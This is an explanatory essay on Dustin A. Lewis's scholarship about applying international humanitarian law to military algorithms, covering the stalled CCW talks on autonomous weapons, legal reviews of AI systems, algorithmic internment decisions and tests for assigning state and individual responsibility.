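# Dustin A. Lewis on securing respect for international law when algorithms are used in war

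## War algorithms, the law of war and the three pathways

Dustin A. Lewis is research director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). Since 2016 he has written about how the law of war applies to the use of software in fighting. In 2020 he published two texts on what states and others can do to secure respect for that law. The first is a commentary that sets out three lines of action, which he calls pathways. The second is an article with a test of whether anyone could bear legal responsibility for a given use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

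### What counts as a war algorithm

The commentary concerns "war algorithms", a term that Lewis introduced with two Harvard colleagues, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh. Their *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016) defines a war algorithm as an algorithm that is expressed in computer code, put into effect through a constructed system, and capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. The system might be a stationary turret, a missile, or a vehicle with or without a crew. The three are mainly concerned with systems that can help to make a choice and carry it out with no further human intervention.

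An algorithm can count as a war algorithm even if nobody designed it for war. Lewis said this explicitly in *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, an Inverse magazine article from the time of the report. This makes the definition very wide. Read literally, it covers route-planning software written for delivery vans, since an army could load the same software into a supply truck. Because the term covers both targeting systems and delivery schedules, a government cannot use it to decide which of them to worry about.

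The definition was deliberately broad. Most of the debate in 2016 was about autonomous weapons, roughly those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, but states had not agreed on a definition of them. PILAC's executive summary of the report describes a range from an automated component of an existing weapon to a platform that can itself sense, learn and launch attacks. Lawyers can usually identify the relevant rule and start applying it to a weapon without knowing its inner workings, but not when they disagree about what sort of thing they are assessing.

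The technology also has many uses besides weapons. In PHAP's interview *War algorithms and international law*, Lewis gave the examples of guarding and transporting detainees, controlling crowds in occupied territory, performing surgery at a distance, and allocating food, water and shelter. Much of the technology is modular, so a component used in a weapon one year can be used in something else the next. A rule that covers only weapons would then no longer apply to it.

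Focusing on algorithms also takes in more of the people who exercise power over them, including programmers, companies, military lawyers and members of armed groups as well as soldiers and commanders. The report describes three ways to hold all these people and bodies answerable for the design, development or use of a war algorithm. A state can bear responsibility for breaking international law, and an individual can face trial for an international crime. The third way, "scrutiny governance", can operate before anything has gone wrong and covers monitoring, codes of conduct and technical design that makes software easier to audit.

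### The law that applies

International law is the only binding framework that states have agreed on for conduct in armed conflict. It comes from treaties, custom and general principles of law. Its main branch for this purpose is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. According to a later handbook chapter, *On 'Responsible AI' in War* (Lewis, 2022), obligations fall primarily on states, but international organisations such as the United Nations and NATO can also have them. So can non-state parties, which are organised armed groups that fight against states or each other. IHL applies equally to all parties to a conflict, including non-state parties. Individuals are separately responsible under international criminal law for war crimes and other international crimes.

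Three sets of rules come up most often in debates about military AI:

- Distinction: parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Proportionality: parties must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
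- Precautions: parties must take constant care to spare civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, they must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

None of these rules mentions computers, and all of them call for judgment. In 2016 PILAC listed four judgments in IHL that code might or might not be able to make. They concern the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, the assessment of when expected harm is excessive, perfidy (which involves betraying an enemy's confidence in the protection of the law), and whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property. A program can estimate how many people are inside a building, but the treaties supply no formula for deciding whether that number is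 excessive given what the attacker stands to gain.

Lawyers call rules of this kind primary obligations and distinguish them from secondary rules, which govern what happens after a breach. Suppose software wrongly marks an apartment block as an arms depot and an air force bombs it. The primary obligations of distinction and precautions determine what the air force had to do. The secondary rules, known as the law of state responsibility, determine whether the bombing counts as the conduct of a particular state (attribution), whether it breached an obligation, whether any excuse applies, and what the state must now do, which is normally to end the wrongful conduct and make reparation.

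Under criminal law, a prosecutor would have to tie the same bombing to a natural person and prove that this person had the required state of mind, including intent and knowledge. A state may therefore be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This matters particularly for software, because many people may each contribute a small part to a bad result without any of them intending it.

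In 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions failed to muster the political support for a new forum on compliance with IHL. In its conclusion to the 2016 report, PILAC cites this as a sign of an older weakness in the law, which is that IHL lacks dependable enforcement against states even where its content seems adequate. PILAC also judges that IHL and international criminal law already address many, though perhaps not all, of the concerns about autonomous weapons.

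### The deadlock of 2020

States have argued over that "perhaps" mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular weapons. They held informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014, and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the discussions. The GGE works by consensus, so any state can block a substantive step.

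Its main product by 2020 was a list of 11 guiding principles. The GGE agreed on ten of them in 2018 as "possible" principles. In 2019 it dropped that qualifier and added a principle on human-machine interaction, and the CCW's parties adopted the full list that November. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint the list in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. Under the principles, IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, and humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must also determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, a check known as legal review. Other principles deal with hacking, the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapons, and the habit of describing machines as though they were people.

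A state could accept all of these principles and still hold any view on whether a new treaty is needed, since states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principles also leave open how much control a human must have. In the same year, the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's final report, despite criticism from Brazil, Costa Rica and others.

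Lewis described the resulting stalemate in *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security article he wrote in the autumn of 2020. One side, which included the United States, Russia, Australia, Israel and a few others, held that existing law mostly suffices. Their best argument is that autonomy can make it easier to obey the law. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the GGE, supports this argument with examples from existing military practice. Some anti-aircraft rounds destroy themselves in the air, so they do less damage on the ground if they miss. Image-recognition software can search more surveillance video than analysts could watch, and may reveal civilians a commander would have overlooked. Automatic defences against rockets and mortars give troops time to consider a response before they fire back. The paper also cites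 the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. It concludes that states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise or ban it.

Russia went further, arguing that highly autonomous systems remove errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by their ethical and religious attitudes. The disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will reported in 2019 that Russia also held that each state should decide for itself what forms human control takes.

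The American examples are good evidence that precision and better information can spare civilians, but weaker evidence for letting a machine choose whom to attack. In several of them, including the Thanh Hoa bridge, a human had already picked the target and the technology helped to hit it. The working paper treats guidance and target selection as parts of one continuum, while the other side objects specifically to machines selecting targets.

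The other side consisted of dozens of states and a coalition of advocacy groups, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW's parties assign a GGE to negotiate a legally binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" in lethal autonomous weapons. The critical functions are selecting targets and attacking them. Human Rights Watch (2018) backed the proposal and wanted negotiations to begin in 2019. In the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, Lewis (2020) explains that this and similar proposals rest on the view that it is illegitimate, and is or should be unlawful, for machines to control decisions about force when humans have too little capacity to intervene, oversee or judge.

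One version of the argument is ethical and does not depend on predictions of how well machines will perform. Another is legal and harder for the first camp to dismiss. A commander who must judge whether harm will be excessive needs to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, raised this concern about predictability in 2020, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the following year's SIPRI chapter. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States responded with national measures such as risk assessment, training and more legal advisers.

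States that wanted a treaty also asked how anyone could verify the claimed humanitarian benefits. Outsiders cannot easily do so, because armed forces rarely disclose how they configure their sensors, data and algorithms. Lewis calls this a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already hard to understand. The secrecy also makes it hard for critics to show that a system in use has made compliance worse.

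A third group of states wanted more detailed discussion and was not pressing for a treaty, or not yet. France and Germany proposed a declaration that would commit states politically but not legally. Some in this middle group feared that if the United States and Russia refused to move, the states that wanted a treaty would leave and negotiate one elsewhere. There might then be two sets of rules, one of which the countries most likely to build the weapons would not have joined.

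The GGE met on 21–25 September 2020, partly online because of the pandemic, and Russia was absent for the first time since the group's creation. Lewis found no public explanation. Bruun reports that Russia had opposed online and hybrid meetings and wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person, and she suggests that it may have exploited this procedural dispute to halt the process. The absence mattered because the group worked by consensus, so Russia could later reject whatever the others worked out. "The bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room," the Chilean delegate said. The organisers cancelled the November session. Five years later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), writing on behalf of a larger group, were still inviting the other parties to move towards negotiations.

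Lewis traced the impasse to two disagreements. States differed over what an autonomous weapon is and whether they had to settle that before doing anything else. They also differed over what existing law permits, requires and forbids in practice. A state acting alone can make some progress on the second disagreement by working out and publishing its own view of the law.

### Three pathways

The December 2020 commentary *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (Lewis, 2020) takes the impasse as given and argues that the debate is also too narrow. States' work on these technologies mostly concerns weapons and the means and methods of warfare. According to its abstract, people may come to depend on war algorithms in many other decisions, including whom to detain, how to protect civilians, how to conduct missions at sea, what legal advice to give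 and how to organise supplies. Intergovernmental talks rarely consider these uses.

Some war algorithms are not new. Lewis's 2022 chapter notes that the United States used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to schedule transport of supplies and personnel in the Gulf War of 1990–91. It also cites reports that Israeli authorities filtered social-media data with algorithms in order to prevent attacks by Palestinians, and that over 200 arrests followed. Lewis could not tell whether that technology counted as AI, but the term "war algorithm" applies either way. The wider term is useful here because a wrongful arrest may involve no weapon, so even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover it.

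Lewis names three pathways in the abstract. An actor can form positions on key legal issues and express them publicly. It can also take measures concerning its own conduct, such as checking a system before using it, or steps concerning the behaviour of others. Lewis addresses these pathways to states, international organisations, non-state parties to armed conflicts "and others". This audience is wider than the membership of the GGE, where armed groups have no seat even though IHL binds them.

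Lewis describes each pathway as "arguably necessary" if international law is to be fit for purpose, but says that there are "no doubt many others" and that none is sufficient. A government achieves little if it publishes a careful legal position and then ignores it in its own operations. If it behaves well but stays silent, other states have nothing to follow or dispute. If it attends only to its own conduct, it leaves its allies and adversaries to do as they like.

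Both camps in Geneva can accept the programme because the abstract's wording is that law "is — or becomes — fit for purpose". A state that thinks existing law suffices can use the pathways to show how it applies that law, and a state that wants a treaty can use them to show where the law has gaps. A government can begin on all three without the consent of the other parties to the CCW, so Russia's absence from talks in Geneva need not delay it. But the pathways place no obligation on a reluctant government beyond those it already has.

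## Keeping one's own use of a war algorithm lawful

The second pathway consists of measures an actor applies to its own conduct, and it is the one a government controls most fully. Lewis details these measures in a 2022 handbook chapter, published two years after the commentary as a contribution to debates about "responsible AI". The chapter sets out eight preconditions that people acting for a state or an international organisation arguably must meet for their use of AI in an armed conflict to respect international law. Respect here means both obeying the law and making it possible to establish responsibility for a breach. Lewis argues that failing to meet even one precondition may be enough to prevent such respect. He wrote the preconditions for states and international organisations, so an armed group following this pathway would have to adapt them.

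### From planning to reparation

Suppose an army wants software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage and guides munitions to them. The chapter mentions engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers but doesn't give each a task. In most armed forces, they would probably divide the work as follows.

Before anyone switches the software on, the army must make sure that people, not the software, apply the law. This duty covers everyone who acts for the state. The army has failed in it if nobody can name the person who judged an attack to be lawful.

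Those people must also understand well enough how the software will perform, and what effects it will have, in the conditions where it will be used. Engineers can explain that it depends on a certain camera, map or data link, but operators and commanders need to know how reliable those will be in the local terrain and weather, and with refugees on the road. It is a bad sign if an operator cannot say what would make the software mistake a tractor for a tank. Armies that buy their software are especially at risk of not understanding it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that the wish to make military AI "lawful by design" may lead a state to trust its supplier too much.

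Legal advisers then identify the law that binds the state in this conflict, which depends on custom and on the treaties the state has joined. They have failed if, for example, they apply the rules for wars between states to a civil war. The advisers and the commander must also assess whether the planned use would be lawful in the circumstances they expect. The use may go ahead only if it passes this assessment, and only under the conditions that allowed it to pass. They have failed if they make no assessment or rely on one written for a different place or purpose.

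The fifth precondition applies before and during use. Commanders impose the limits that the law requires, perhaps on the area, the hours or the types of target, and operators and engineers apply them. If conditions change materially, for instance because civilians return to a village, people must work out new limits, and the software must not keep attacking under the old ones. Where the law requires it, someone must also be able to monitor, suspend or cancel the operation.

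Afterwards, investigators and legal advisers check whether the use complied with the law. They need to establish who did what, and whether the software performed as expected and within its limits, which they cannot do without logs. If they suspect a violation, they must assess attribution, breach and any excuse under the law of state responsibility. Investigators who record a "technical malfunction" and close the file have skipped these steps. If there was a breach without an excuse, officials must carry out the legal consequences, such as ending the conduct and making reparation. Failure at this stage is easy to see because the practice continues or the victims receive nothing.

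The steps after use are the weakest part of the scheme because they rely on a state to investigate itself and then impose consequences on itself. The earlier steps are easier for a willing government to take. A commander presumably does not have to read source code, but Lewis does not say how much understanding is "sufficient."

### Legal reviews and the 16 elements

Some armed forces already have a legal review procedure that partly addresses whether their use of a war algorithm would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to conduct such a review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A weapon that would always be unlawful should never be fielded, and one that would be unlawful only in some circumstances needs restrictions on its use.

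Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that over 170 states are parties to the Protocol but cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 known to carry out reviews. The United States, which is not a party, conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions' requirement to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Under that duty, every state must review a weapon before fielding it, but only for compliance with IHL and not necessarily during development.

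In a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Lewis recalls that, according to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted Article 36, a state's finding in a review is not binding internationally. Reviewers in different countries also do not apply the same rules. Some states were considering whether to take into account not only IHL but also human rights law, which traditionally permits much less killing and destruction.

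The same post lists 16 elements that reviewers of AI-related weapons might consider. Lewis does not say that the law requires states to consider any of them, nor does he rank them. Four concern people's place in the use of the weapon: humans should keep their legal agency, the use should be attributable to a state and an individual, human intent and knowledge should remain, and only humans should make the value judgments that IHL calls for. Two more concern evidence. People should be able to explain a use of the weapon and to reconstruct its inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs, and who adopted them, well enough for a court to examine.

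Five elements concern the contents of the software. Reviewers would examine its representations of the world, its biases, the dependencies between its parts, and its use of proxies, measurable features that stand in for legal ones. A program might, for example, treat frequent calls to a known fighter as a proxy for taking part in the fighting, although the caller could be the fighter's mother. Reviewers would also check for what Lewis calls "normative inversion". IHL presumes that people are civilians, and software would invert this presumption if it treated everyone as open to attack until the data showed otherwise. This is perhaps the most useful item on the list, because such a default could go unnoticed in software that otherwise performs well in tests.

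The remaining five concern operation: monitoring, thresholds for switching the system off or reviewing it again, a halt when a critical safety feature degrades, limits on "improvisation", and maintenance that anticipates failures. The list gives a reviewer good questions but doesn't set standards for acceptable answers, so two states could both examine a weapon for bias and reach opposite conclusions about how much is acceptable.

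Even a careful review may have little effect on how troops later use a system. American reviewers consider whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. These are mostly questions about a type of weapon, while Lewis's chapter requires each use to be assessed in its circumstances. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed an Article 36 review. In their view, the problem lay more in how the systems were used, because they produced so many targets so quickly. They also cite Project Maven, an American video-analysis tool that became a targeting tool as operators experimented with it. Approval for video analysis would not cover targeting.

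### Weapons that change in the field

Software makes such changes much easier. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025), US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough give the example of an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks, so an autonomous weapon's sensors stop recognising them. The troops need an update, perhaps within hours. But if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, US Army rules invalidate its original legal opinion and require a central office to issue a new one. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine.

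They suggest that lawyers in the field could conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve a base system and let regional commands review modifications. They also suggest a fast-track board that would use AI to screen and prioritise cases. Buchan's analysis points to a difficulty with conducting reviews in the field. Article 36 allows a commander to conduct one, but the commander and legal adviser there may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or access to experts who have it. Approving a base system centrally, with tested limits on what units may change, seems the better compromise because it leaves the hardest technical work to the people equipped to do it.

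That still leaves open whether retraining a lawful weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them is a substantial change. The answer is less important under Lewis's preconditions, because they require people to reconsider the limits on the software's use if its dependencies or the conditions of use have changed materially, whether or not lawyers would call it a new weapon.

The ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 to discuss these problems. According to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), they considered how reviews can work when many non-traditional actors develop weapons and the systems receive continual updates. Lewis told them that human decision-makers still carry out IHL obligations when they use AI, and urged them to spell out how humans do so in practice for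 each obligation. He also introduced a structured tool for this analysis that was still in preparation. PILAC's account reports no agreed answer on when an update needs a new review.

### Uses that are not weapons

Even a better system of weapons reviews would miss a lot. In *Why Detention, Humanitarian Services, Maritime Systems, and Legal Advice Merit Greater Attention*, an April 2020 article for the legal blog Opinio Juris, Lewis identifies four areas that had received too little systematic study.

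Uncrewed naval systems are the closest to weapons, and many carry them. Lawyers do not know which rules apply to these systems. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and its crew, so a vessel with nobody aboard may not qualify. It might instead count as a torpedo, which must sink or become harmless after missing its target, or as a naval mine. Until a navy decides how to classify these vessels, its lawyers cannot reliably identify the applicable law or assess a mission against it.

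In humanitarian work, software might forecast needs and distribute aid faster and more fairly. But it might also rely on poor data, since reliable information is hard to collect in a war, and its developers may live far from the people affected. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, found few public examples of states relying extensively on AI for such work. They advise officials to identify the legal obligation and the thinking it requires, then work out what part AI would play, whether it would serve the humanitarian purpose, and whether a responsible person could still exercise judgment. An efficient food-distribution program could still fail to serve the humanitarian purpose, for example by leaving out families who are too frightened to register.

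Legal advice is the area where a mistake could spread to all the others. Lewis worries that lawyers may end up validating decisions that others have reached by computation. In 2020 he saw few people rushing to automate legal advice on IHL, although several armed forces had long used computational analysis in assessments of distinction and proportionality. The fast-track board that McKee and Colclough propose would bring software closer to legal advice by letting it influence which weapons the lawyers examine first.

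### A risk score and the test for internment

Detention is the clearest example of what goes wrong when a number is used in place of a legal judgment. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows a state to intern civilians, meaning to detain them for security reasons without a criminal charge. A state may do this on its own territory only if its security makes it "absolutely necessary", and in territory it occupies only if it considers it necessary "for imperative reasons of security". EJIL: Talk!'s *GC IV* explains that internment should be exceptional in both cases.

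Suppose an occupying army uses a program to score residents from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to attack its troops, and a shopkeeper scores 87. At best, the score means that people with similar data have often turned out to be dangerous. To intern the shopkeeper, an official must establish that this particular person is a threat, and that the threat makes internment necessary because a milder measure, such as regular reporting to the authorities, would not be enough. The score is some evidence of a threat but almost no evidence that internment is necessary.

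It may not even be good evidence on the first. Suppose 100 of a city's 100,000 residents are planning attacks, and the program correctly classifies 95% of attackers and 95% of everyone else. It would flag 95 attackers and 4,995 harmless people, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be dangerous. These figures are invented, and they probably make the program look better than it would be. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Detention* (2025), Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, explains that risk tools in civilian courts use data such as past convictions and behaviour in prison. An army will usually have no such records for the people it detains and must rely on intelligence and behavioural proxies. A tool designed for one society may therefore mislead badly in another, a problem experts call the "portability trap".

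Pejic knew of no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm alone had decided to detain someone, but armies already use biometric identification widely. In Afghanistan, coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people and used them to check detainees against watchlists. The Taliban gained control of databases and devices in 2021, and reports followed that its fighters were using them to find, detain or execute former security personnel. An army that assessed only its own intended use of the data would have missed this danger.

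The shopkeeper also has a right to know the reasons for internment and to have the decision reviewed. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, noted in 2025 that internees may not learn the reasons, both because officials do not fully understand the software's recommendation and because they may withhold secret intelligence. They consider a system unlikely to comply with IHL if it cannot give internees meaningful information about why they are being held. A review board also cannot properly check the decision if it sees only the score that led to the internment.

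States should start in peacetime by conducting legal reviews of detention software, possibly using their existing procedures for weapons, and repeat them whenever the purpose, setting or legal framework changes. They could also "shadow test" the software by running it alongside real operations without letting it influence decisions, and have experts examine the results afterwards. This is much safer than experimenting on detainees, but it can't show whether the software was right about people who were interned, because nobody can observe whether they would have attacked if they had stayed free. The safest use of a score would be as a reason to open a file, after which an official would write a decision that could be justified without the score.

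### Whether human approval is enough

All of this rests on Lewis's claim that only humans may exercise and implement the law. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (Lewis and Sweeney 2025) gives the fullest defence of it. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in 1923 that states "can act only by and through their agents and representatives", and when the rules took shape those agents could only be people. Lewis and Sweeney argue that if a state relied solely on a machine to perform an obligation, and nobody could trace the result to a person acting for the state, the state's responsibility might not arise. They cite official statements from states including the United States, Britain and Russia that place legal duties or responsibility on people, and they found no state that expressly takes the opposite view.

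Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge that this silence does not prove a rule. We cannot say that states forbade machines from making legal decisions if they never imagined it, and software may come to do some of the work better than people. Lewis and Sweeney therefore distinguish administering an obligation from carrying out the mental tasks it involves. A program might estimate how many civilians are in a building, where the law permits this, but a person must remain in charge of performing the obligation that the estimate contributes to.

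The claim therefore rules out a system that interns and releases people with no official involved, and a government cannot use the excuse that the computer decided. The argument from responsibility establishes little more than that, because an officer who switches on an automatic internment system is an agent of the state, so there is already a human act to attribute. Whether a person must also consider each case depends on the particular obligation. The argument that someone must is strong for internment, because the law requires an individual determination.

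Lewis and Sweeney propose a standard they call cognitive agency. An official must be aware of the obligation, intend in good faith to perform it, and ensure that someone or something carries out each necessary task well enough. An official who only clicks "approve" would often fall short. A person who approves a list of names without knowing the test for internment does not meet the standard, and someone who knows the test but has ten seconds per name can hardly ensure that anyone has considered alternatives to internment. Approval could be enough if the official has seen the evidence, understands the program's errors and has a real opportunity to refuse.

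Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this will be common. It warns that opaque systems and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, weaken the judgment that compliance depends on. Lewis's 2020 article ends with a comparison to a 2015 case in which an American appeals court reasoned that a person doing tasks a machine could perform entirely was not practising law. Lewis and Sweeney do not say in general how much reliance is too much, so a government could describe almost any approval as an exercise of judgment. That claim would be more convincing if the government showed how long officials spend on each case, how often they reject the software's recommendation, and what reasons they give when they accept it.

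## Testing whether anyone could be held responsible

Figures on how officials use a program would also help outsiders hold the government to account. Lewis's 2020 article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* starts from what those outsiders would need. Lewis proposes that before a state develops, buys or uses an AI tool for armed conflict, its lawyers should identify the conditions needed for anyone to assign legal responsibility for the tool's use, and then check whether those conditions would be met.

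### From a rule to a list of attributes

A lawyer begins with one of the general concepts that make up responsibility, such as attribution or breach. She then takes a rule that the planned use might break and turns its wording into features that the use must have, which Lewis calls specific attributes. For example, if the rule requires attackers to cancel an attack in certain circumstances, one attribute is that somebody can cancel it. She then checks whether the planned use has every attribute. If it lacks one, Lewis's argument implies that the use is arguably impermissible.

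A project that fails a check need not end. The lawyer can ask whether it would pass with limits on the people, times, places or targets involved. For example, a tool that confuses fishing boats with patrol boats might fail near a harbour but pass in waters where nobody fishes.

For states, Lewis uses four general concepts: attribution, breach, excuses and consequences. From attribution he derives one attribute, that someone can ascribe an algorithm's use to each state involved. This matters most when allies fight together and share a tool that finds and ranks targets.

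The lists for breach are much longer because a single use of AI may engage hundreds of obligations. Lewis works through two obligations from Additional Protocol I: distinction (Article 48) and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack (Article 57(2)(b)).

| Source | What must be possible |
|---|---|
| Article 48 (six attributes) | Discerning the civilian population; discerning combatants; discerning civilian objects; discerning military objectives; distinguishing civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives; directing operations only against military objectives |
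| Article 57(2)(b) (ten attributes) | Cancelling the attack; suspending it; discerning whether the target is a military objective; discerning whether it has special protection; discerning the civilian deaths the attack may cause; discerning injuries to civilians; discerning damage to civilian objects; discerning a combination of these harms; discerning the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated; evaluating whether the harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage |
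| Cessation (two attributes) | Discerning an initial breach; discerning whether the wrongful act is continuing |
| Attribution, breach and consequences together (one attribute) | Reconstructing the inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs of the software, and who adopted it |

Most of these attributes involve discerning something, and the article leaves open whether a person or a machine must do it. Lewis says this question needs attention under both Article 48 and Article 57. A government could therefore claim to pass the test by citing what its software can detect. In his later work, Lewis closes much of this gap by insisting that people must apply the law.

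The two cessation attributes come from the rule that a state must end a continuing wrongful act and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. Officials cannot follow this rule if nobody can tell that a breach has happened or that later strikes continue it. Lewis infers that outsiders must be able to examine the use. He suggests a similar guide for reconstructability, that perhaps a court should be able to examine it too.

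Lewis says his lists are examples, but he derives nothing in them from excuses, one of his four concepts, and that omission matters for software. As Pacholska explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, which excuses the state, whereas a design flaw that the state overlooked may make it responsible for a poor legal review. A fuller list would include the ability to tell a malfunction from a design flaw.

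### Forty buildings in a week

A hypothetical case shows how the test works. States A and B are allies. A's analysts run a tool that nominates 40 buildings as enemy depots in one week. An officer from A or B approves each nomination, and B's aircraft bomb all 40. The system is supposed to save the data behind each nomination, the software version and the approving officer's name, but a server fault wipes these records for six buildings. B's flight logs survive. Investigators later learn that one of the other 34 buildings was an apartment block. The tool had relied on an old map, although A had a current one.

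For the apartment block, the records are enough to hold the two states responsible. Investigators can see the map, the nomination and the officer's name. They can conclude that the states could have recognized the block as a civilian object but failed to, and can tell the states what to correct.

The six buildings give a mixed result:

- Attribution partly holds. The bombing was B's conduct and the nomination was A's, but nobody can tell which state's officer approved it.
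- The ability to cancel or suspend holds, because the flight logs show that crews could turn back until they released their bombs.
- The other attributes from Articles 48 and 57 are unknown. The officer may have had excellent evidence that each building was a depot, and the lost records do not suggest otherwise.
- Reconstructability fails.
- Both cessation attributes are in serious doubt. Investigators cannot tell from the records whether the old map also affected these six nominations, so they cannot say whether the apartment block was an isolated error or part of a continuing breach.

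Under Lewis's argument, using the tool this way was arguably impermissible while one fault could wipe the records. The allies could fix this by each keeping a copy and sending nothing to aircrews until both copies are saved. It is harder to say how reliable the records must be, and Lewis gives no threshold. Losing six out of 40 is plainly too many, but it would be odd to condemn a system because an enemy missile once destroyed a server.

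The result also does not make the six strikes unlawful, since all six buildings may have been depots. But it does not protect A and B if any of the buildings was not a depot. If photographs, neighbours' accounts and hospital lists show that one building was full of families, a court could find a breach without any records from the software.

### What a prosecutor would need

Lewis repeats the exercise for individuals, using the war crimes provisions of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He considers five concepts: attribution, prohibited conduct, mental elements, modes of responsibility and penalties.

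Two of the attributes are easy to satisfy whenever a person is involved. It must be possible to ascribe the conduct to a natural person, and to imprison or fine that person or, where relevant, take the proceeds of the crime. These attributes mainly stop anyone from naming the software as the culprit.

For prohibited conduct, the lawyer turns the material elements of each relevant crime into attributes. Lewis's example is the crime of bombing undefended places that are not military objectives, where "undefended" means the enemy could occupy them without resistance. He derives seven attributes. Four are discerning towns, villages, dwellings and buildings, and the other three are discerning whether the place is open to occupation, discerning whether it is a military objective, and being able to evaluate that status. A lawyer would have to make a separate list for every other war crime the use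 might involve.

Lewis gets one point of law wrong here. He writes that the listed acts are war crimes so long as people commit them as part of a plan or policy or on a large scale, and that the same condition applies to all war crimes under the statute. Article 8(1) gives the court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular when" they meet that description. When judges at the International Criminal Court (2009) decided which charges Jean-Pierre Bemba should face, they held that those words set a "practical guideline", not a prerequisite. The error does not change Lewis's attributes, because he derives none from the phrase. But a lawyer who followed his wording might wrongly assume that the court could never hear a case about a single deliberate strike on an apartment block.

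The mental elements, intent and knowledge, are the most demanding part. A person intends conduct by meaning to engage in it, and intends a consequence by meaning to cause it or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. Lewis makes each of these an attribute of the use, which must allow a person to mean or be aware of the relevant things. This makes sense as a requirement that people have enough information when they decide to be criminally responsible if the decision is a crime, although it sounds strange to require that a weapon permit criminal intent.

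Modes of responsibility are the ways of taking part in a crime, such as committing it, ordering it or helping with it. Lewis gives the example of helping, where a court must be able to discern aiding, abetting or other assistance. Under the statute, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who supplied a tool knowing it was inaccurate would probably not meet that condition.

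In his 2022 chapter, Lewis considers the same trial from the perspective of the people who conduct it and sets out five preconditions for respecting the statute. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges must apply the law themselves, discover the relevant conduct, determine whether the court has jurisdiction, decide whether the accused is responsible, and ensure that anyone found responsible is penalised. Discovering the conduct may be the hardest in practice, because an army can keep a tool's existence secret.

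### Two objections that Lewis anticipates

Some readers will object that the test creates no new obligations, even though many states want a new treaty. Lewis replies that this objection assumes the treaty proposals already define the new obligation in enough detail, which is disputed. Listing the attributes would set out what existing law requires more precisely than states usually do. Whatever its position in the Geneva deadlock, each state could then use the list to design its own rules or to argue that the law has a gap.

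This is a good answer to a state that wants a treaty because it finds current law vague. It is weaker if the state objects on principle to machines selecting people as targets, because a weapon could have every attribute in the table and still select people as targets.

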